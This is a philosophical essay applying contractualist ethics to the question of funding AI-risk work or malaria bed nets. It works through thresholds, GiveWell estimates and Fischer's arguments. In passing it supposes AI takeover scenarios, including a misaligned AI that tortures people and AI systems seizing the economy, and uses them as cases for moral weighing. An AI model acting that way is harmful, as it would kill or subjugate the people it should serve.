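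## What each answer does to the ranking of AI risk against aid

Most aid doesn't help people like Arthur, whose treatment is almost certain to save him. A mosquito net slightly lowers a child's chance of dying of malaria, and nobody can say afterwards which children the nets saved. Work on AI risk therefore fares better against nets than against Arthur's treatment, and how much better depends on numbers we can partly estimate.

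### Fischer's case for malaria nets

In a Rethink Priorities post, the philosopher Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author use a three-step argument to link contractualism to the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), a charity that provides insecticide-treated nets.

1. If we can prevent a few grave harms that are otherwise certain, we should do so rather than prevent tiny harms to any number of people.
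2. The same is true of risks. A large cut in one person's risk of a harm takes priority over tiny cuts in many people's risks of a similar harm.
3. Nets lower some people's risk of dying by much more than work on extinction lowers anyone's.

So contractualists should give to AMF rather than try to prevent extinction, other things being equal.

The second step uses ex ante complaints. Fischer imagines that Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour and that 200 other people each have a 1% chance. We can remove either Amy's risk or theirs. Helping the 200 would prevent two deaths in expectation and helping Amy only half a death, but Fischer thinks a contractualist should probably help Amy. He doesn't insist on this when the risks are close, so if a thousand people each had a 49% chance of dying, a contractualist could help them instead.

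The third step depends on how much we can lower the risk of extinction. Fischer says people often assume a cut of one basis point, or one in 10,000. He concedes that AI may be an exception. If the risk is high enough and we can reduce it enough, doing so "clearly beats" global poverty work even for a contractualist. But he doubts that most people's views about AI support this, because estimates of the risk vary enormously and many are very low.

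In the discussion under the Rethink Priorities post, Fischer said he was defending only the conditional in its title, *If contractualism, then AMF*, not contractualism itself. He wanted to show that anyone who gives such views some credence probably shouldn't put all their resources into preventing extinction. Even this depends on how we should act when unsure which moral theory is true. Someone who divides her money among theories according to how likely she finds them will give something to bed nets, but someone who goes by how much is at stake under each theory may still give everything to AI work if she thinks Parfit was probably right about how bad extinction would be.

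### A threshold for AI work

We can make the comparison more precise with three quantities:

- *d* is how much AI work lowers each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe that ends humanity;
- *r* is how much aid lowers the chance of death for the person it helps most;
- *k* is how many times stronger a complaint about dying in an extinction is than a complaint about an ordinary death.

Suppose the strength of a complaint is proportional to the change in risk. If we compare complaints one at a time, AI work ranks above aid only if *k* times *d* is at least *r*. If the two are equal, the tie-breaker favours AI work because that work protects more people.

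In Curran's Chancy Treatment, *d* is 0.005% and *r* is almost 100%, so *k* would have to be about 20,000. In her example of the donor and AI safety research, *d* is one in two million, so *k* would have to be about two million. It is hard to believe that dying with everyone else is even twenty times worse than dying alone. But if AI work and aid each lowered someone's risk of death by one percentage point, a *k* of 1 would be enough.

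Extinction would also kill the children who sleep under the nets. So if *k* is 1, above the threshold, AI work would do more for such a child's survival than the net would, and she would have reason to prefer the AI work for her own sake.

### How much a net helps a child

The grantmaker Coefficient Giving describes a grant for about 90 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, a project that AMF has taken on for 2027 to 2029. The charity evaluator GiveWell expects the project to prevent roughly 67,000 deaths, mostly of children under five.

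To estimate *r*, we also need the number of young children the nets will protect. GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* estimates that people use 63% of delivered nets, that each net protects about two people, and that 15% to 20% of those who sleep under nets are children under five. If these rates hold in Congo and no child receives two nets, the grant will protect between 17 and 23 million young children. If we also assume that every death averted is a young child's, each child's risk of dying falls by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points.

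That is an average, but contractualists look for the person with the most at stake. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* reports that in rural areas of Congo with a lot of malaria, mortality among children born in the year after a net campaign was 1.3 percentage points lower. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 0.3, so this result alone doesn't rule out that the nets had no effect. But GiveWell's model implies a similar fall in the first year, of up to 14% of all deaths, compared with 16% in the data.

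A charity could also replace a child's nets as they wear out. GiveWell says in *Against Malaria Foundation* that full, effective coverage cuts malaria deaths among under-fives by 68%. About one child in twelve in Congo dies before age five, and GiveWell attributes more than half of these deaths to malaria. Protecting a child throughout those years might therefore lower her risk of dying by about 2.8 percentage points. This figure is rough because it treats today's death rate as the rate without nets, although some children already have them.

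### How much AI work would have to achieve

Nobody has comparable evidence about *d*, because we can't survey worlds with and without AI safety research. The table therefore shows what *k* would have to be for each of five possible values of *d*. The smallest comes from Curran's donor example, and the next is the basis point that Fischer mentions. The other three are assumptions, not estimates. All changes in risk are in percentage points.

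| Cut in extinction risk (*d*) | One round of nets (*r* = 0.4) | Nets in high-malaria areas (*r* = 1.3) | Nets throughout early childhood (*r* = 2.8) | Certain rescue (*r* = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 8,000 | 26,000 | 56,000 | 2,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 130 | 280 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 13 | 28 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 20 |

At one basis point, AI work ranks below bed nets unless an extinction death is at least 40 times worse than an ordinary one. At one percentage point, the two rank close together.

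AI work can at most eliminate the risk from AI, so the size of that risk limits its benefit. Suppose, for illustration, that the typical American in Coleman and colleagues' survey is right to put the chance of extinction this century at about 5%, that all of the risk comes from AI, and that any catastrophe would happen while today's children are alive. With a *k* of 1, AI work would match one round of nets if it removed 8% of that risk, and nets throughout early childhood if it removed 56%. But the public has no special insight into AI, and if the true risk were 0.1%, even eliminating it wouldn't match one round of nets.

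The result also depends on how much money is involved. GiveWell estimates that it costs roughly $17 to $21 to get one more young child under a net in the countries where it supports AMF's campaigns. A larger budget protects more children, but it doesn't help any one of them more. AI work helps everyone at once, and more money may lower each person's risk further. So a donor with $1,000 will almost always find a stronger complaint among children without nets, while a group of governments that could lower the risk of extinction by a percentage point might not. If contractualists assess principles by what happens when people in general follow them, it makes sense to compare everything we could do about AI with everything we could do about malaria. That is less favourable to AI work than comparing it with one round of nets.

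Measuring complaints ex ante also makes the case for bed nets depend on how the recipients are chosen. Fischer compares giving to AMF to giving nets to people chosen at random in a region. If $1,000 protects 50 children chosen at random from 20 million, each child's risk of dying falls by only about one in 100 million, which is far less than Curran's figure for AI research. If the donor picks a village first, the same money gives 50 particular children a complaint 400,000 times as strong. It is hard to see why picking the village first should matter so much, when the children in the next village are just as likely to die.

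A reader of the Rethink Priorities post gave a starker example. One missile will kill Bob, who is alone in a field, and another will kill a thousand unidentified residents of large cities. If the cities are big enough, the ex ante view implies that we should save Bob. Fischer considers this a serious but not decisive problem, because he thinks every moral theory has some terrible implications.

Measuring complaints ex post avoids this problem and makes nets much harder to outrank. Malaria kills children one by one, so tens of thousands of nets will almost certainly save somebody, and whoever that is has nearly a full complaint of death. This makes *r* close to 100. If we still compare complaints one at a time, even a five-point cut in the risk of extinction ranks below nets unless *k* is about 20.

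### Which answers raise *k*

So far the calculation has mostly assumed that *k* is 1, but it could be slightly lower for some people. If a catastrophe in twenty years kills someone who is two today, she will have had about a third of her life, whereas malaria might kill her before she starts school. If the strength of a complaint depends on how many years a person loses, her complaint about the catastrophe is perhaps 0.7 times as strong as her complaint about malaria. But children who are two when the catastrophe happens will lose as much as any malaria victim, so if people who will exist can also have complaints, *k* is still about 1.

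Of the further objections to extinction, only lost projects clearly raise *k*, and not by much. Even if Judith, the cancer researcher, thought the failure of her work was as bad as her own death, *k* would be only 2 for her. AI work would then need to lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.4 to match one round of nets, which is still twenty times Fischer's basis point. Judith, who is fifty, may also not have the strongest complaint against extinction, since a small child has far more years to lose, though almost no projects that need successors.

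If people saw an AI takeover coming, *k* would rise a little further, because they would spend months or years in fear. But malaria also frightens people, especially parents who have already lost a child to it.

Possible people don't affect *k*, which concerns those who would die. They add complainants, but each has a weak complaint. If missing out on a life is a hundredth as bad as losing one, AI work would have to lower the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points before a possible person's complaint was as strong as that of a child without a net. On Fischer's view their complaints are weaker still, because any particular person is so unlikely to exist. He points out that a man produces about two trillion sperm in his lifetime and a woman has about 350,000 eggs, so even a given couple has roughly 700,000 trillion possible children.

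Counting the dead also adds people with complaints, but the small chance of making a difference weakens their complaints too. A one in 10,000 chance of keeping a soldier's sacrifice worthwhile counts for very little against a child's safety. Some of the dead gave their lives to fight disease, so they would have reason to want people to distribute the nets instead.

The ranking compares complaints, so it leaves out humanity's own value, which isn't a complaint. A reader of the Rethink Priorities post asked why we should care about the ranking in that case. If contractualism covers only what we owe to each other, it may not tell us what we ought to do all things considered. Fischer suggested that a contractualist could reply either that what we owe to each other is all of morality, or that it already takes our other values into account and so should override them. Scanlon would reject the first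 reply. The second is close to his own view, which the case of Leila and the embryos puts in doubt.

But even if humanity's value can outweigh what we owe to someone, it may not favour AI work over nets. Suppose the reason to save humanity shrinks in proportion to the chance of succeeding, and AI work costing as much as the Congo grant would lower the risk by one basis point. Humanity's survival, not counting the lives of the people who would die, would then have to be worth 670 million lives for a one in 10,000 chance of securing it to be worth as much as saving 67,000 people. Some people will think it is worth that much or more.

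All of this concerns donors who are choosing whom to help, but people who build dangerous AI systems create the risk themselves. Fischer allows that a claim of justice can be stronger than an ordinary claim to aid, but he doubts that it always wins. In his example, Bill has maliciously broken Ann's window and can either repair it or save a stranger from a slow, agonizing death, and he should save the stranger. But a company that could avoid endangering everyone by delaying a product usually doesn't have to let a stranger die to do so. It would mostly give up money, so the people it endangers may still have the stronger complaint even if *d* is far smaller than in the table.

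### Adding up small risks

Partial aggregation changes the ranking more than any plausible value of *k* does. With about eight billion people alive, cutting extinction risk by one basis point prevents 800,000 deaths in expectation, compared with 67,000 for the Congo grant. If we can add up the complaints on both sides, AI work ranks above the grant, provided it costs about the same, and it would do so even if it cut the risk by only nine in a million.

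Whether complaints about extinction can be added up against a competing complaint depends on how much weaker they are. Curran argues that tiny risks of death are too weak to count against Arthur's near-certain death. But the child without a net has a weaker complaint than Arthur. One round of nets removes a risk of about one in 250, which is only 40 times as large as one in 10,000. If you could remove a stranger's one in 250 chance of dying by taking on a one in 10,000 chance of dying yourself, it would be good of you to do so, but it isn't obvious that you would have to. If you wouldn't have to, complaints about extinction pass Curran's Sacrifice Test against a complaint about malaria, even if they fail it against Arthur's.

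A related problem for Fischer's argument concerns Arthur and the nets. Readers of the Rethink Priorities post objected that ex ante contractualism doesn't support AMF at all. A child facing a 0.3% risk has a far weaker complaint than someone who will certainly die without an expensive operation, so we should apparently pay for operations instead. One reader guessed that contractualists would end up paying around a million dollars for each life saved.

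Another reader replied that any risk of death, however small, might be close enough to certain death to count against it. The many children protected by nets could then outweigh the one patient who needs an operation. Fischer said he would have suggested the same reply. But if every risk of death counts, so does a one in 10,000 risk of dying in an AI catastrophe, and eight billion people face that risk, so AI work ranks above nets.

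Fischer could instead set a limit, so that a complaint counts against another only if it is at least, say, a thousandth as strong. The children's complaints are 1/250 as strong as Arthur's, so they count against his, and together they outweigh it. Complaints about extinction are 1/40 as strong as the children's, so they count against theirs, and together they outweigh them. But complaints about extinction are only 1/10,000 as strong as Arthur's, so they don't count against his. We should then choose nets over saving Arthur, AI work over nets, and saving Arthur over AI work, which leaves no best option.

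A contractualist can break this circle by measuring every complaint against the strongest one that anyone has. Arthur's complaint would then exclude the complaints about extinction, and the nets would rank above AI work. But if Arthur had never fallen ill, AI work would rank higher. It is odd for his illness to settle a choice between two options that do nothing for him. In practice, there is always someone like Arthur, so this version of partial aggregation would usually support Fischer's conclusion when *d* is only a basis point.

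The next table leaves Arthur out and compares AI work with one round of nets. We assume that the two cost the same, that *k* is 1, and that *r* is 0.4 points measured ex ante.

| How we compare complaints | AI work lowers the risk by 0.01 points | AI work lowers the risk by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, ex ante | Nets | AI work |
| One at a time, ex post | Nets | Nets |
| Partial aggregation, ex ante | AI work, if a gap of 40 to 1 is close enough | AI work |
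| Partial aggregation, ex post | Nets, unless a gap of 10,000 to 1 is close enough | AI work, if a gap of 100 to 1 is close enough |
| Adding up all complaints | AI work | AI work |

### If people survive but live badly

AI might also leave people alive in terrible conditions, which contractualism treats very differently from extinction. Fischer considers a person whose chance of being kept alive under torture for fifty years and then killed falls from 0.02% to 0.01%. He thinks she may have a stronger claim to help than someone whose chance of dying now falls from 20% to 10%. The second person's risk falls by a thousand times as much, so the first person's claim is stronger only if the torture is at least a thousand times as bad as dying.

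If it is that bad, *k* is 1,000 for such a fate, and efforts to prevent it would match one round of nets if they lowered its probability by only four in a million. No complaint about extinction is nearly as strong, because someone who dies in an extinction loses her life once, like anyone else who dies, while there may be almost no limit to how much a person can suffer.

Rethink Priorities still favours malaria nets, partly because such a future is so unlikely. AI would have to be misaligned in a very specific way, very powerful, and able to cause suffering far worse than death. Fischer also thinks contractualists may ignore sufficiently small probabilities. He asks us to imagine telling a child that we didn't protect him from malaria because we preferred to reduce a tiny risk that AI would torture people in the future.

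That would be a hard conversation, but the example relies on hindsight, because the child in it is known to catch malaria. On the ex ante view Fischer uses, we owe a justification to a child who has a small chance of dying of malaria and might also live in the terrible future. If we could reduce both risks by equal amounts, he would want us to tackle the risk of torture first. Uncertainty about whether AI work makes any difference seems a better reason to prefer nets.

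Suppose AI systems take over the economy and leave people poor, powerless and likely to die at forty, though still glad to be alive. People alive today would rather live in this world than die, so their complaints against it are weaker than their complaints against extinction. But people born later could also complain about it, because they would exist and suffer from it.

Fischer would give future people's complaints almost no weight, because any particular one of them is extremely unlikely to exist. He rejects the idea that we owe justifications to future people, whoever they turn out to be, because most people don't care about justifying themselves to anyone in the far future. But his view would also exclude many of the children whom nets protect. The children in GiveWell's survey data were born in the year after the campaign, so most of them hadn't been conceived when someone paid for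 the nets. It would be absurd to say that they had almost no claim to protection. If a child born next year can have a strong complaint even though we don't know who she will be, so can a child born in 2150, although we may be much less able to help her.

If we allow complaints from whoever will exist, a future of poverty that lasts a million years instead of a thousand may give a thousand times as many people a complaint. If we can add their complaints up, or use their number to break a tie, the case for preventing that future becomes much stronger. The number of good lives that extinction prevents doesn't strengthen the case against it in this way, because people who never exist have no complaints.

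This might seem to mean that we should prefer extinction, which would be a strange choice to make for the sake of people who would be glad to be alive. Suppose the only alternatives are the poor, powerless future and one in which everybody alive agrees to have no children and lives out a comfortable life. Billions would have something to complain about in the first, and nobody would have a strong complaint about the second.

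Kumar's approach to future people suggests a way to avoid this. Someone in the position of a future person has reason to want freedom and a long life, so she can complain if we fail to make AI safe when we could have. If safe AI isn't possible, the only alternative leaves nobody in her position, so it can't give anyone there a better life. Her complaint therefore supports making AI safe but not choosing extinction. But if future people's lives would be pure misery, they would have a complaint about being created at all, and contractualists would have to count it in favour of letting humanity end.
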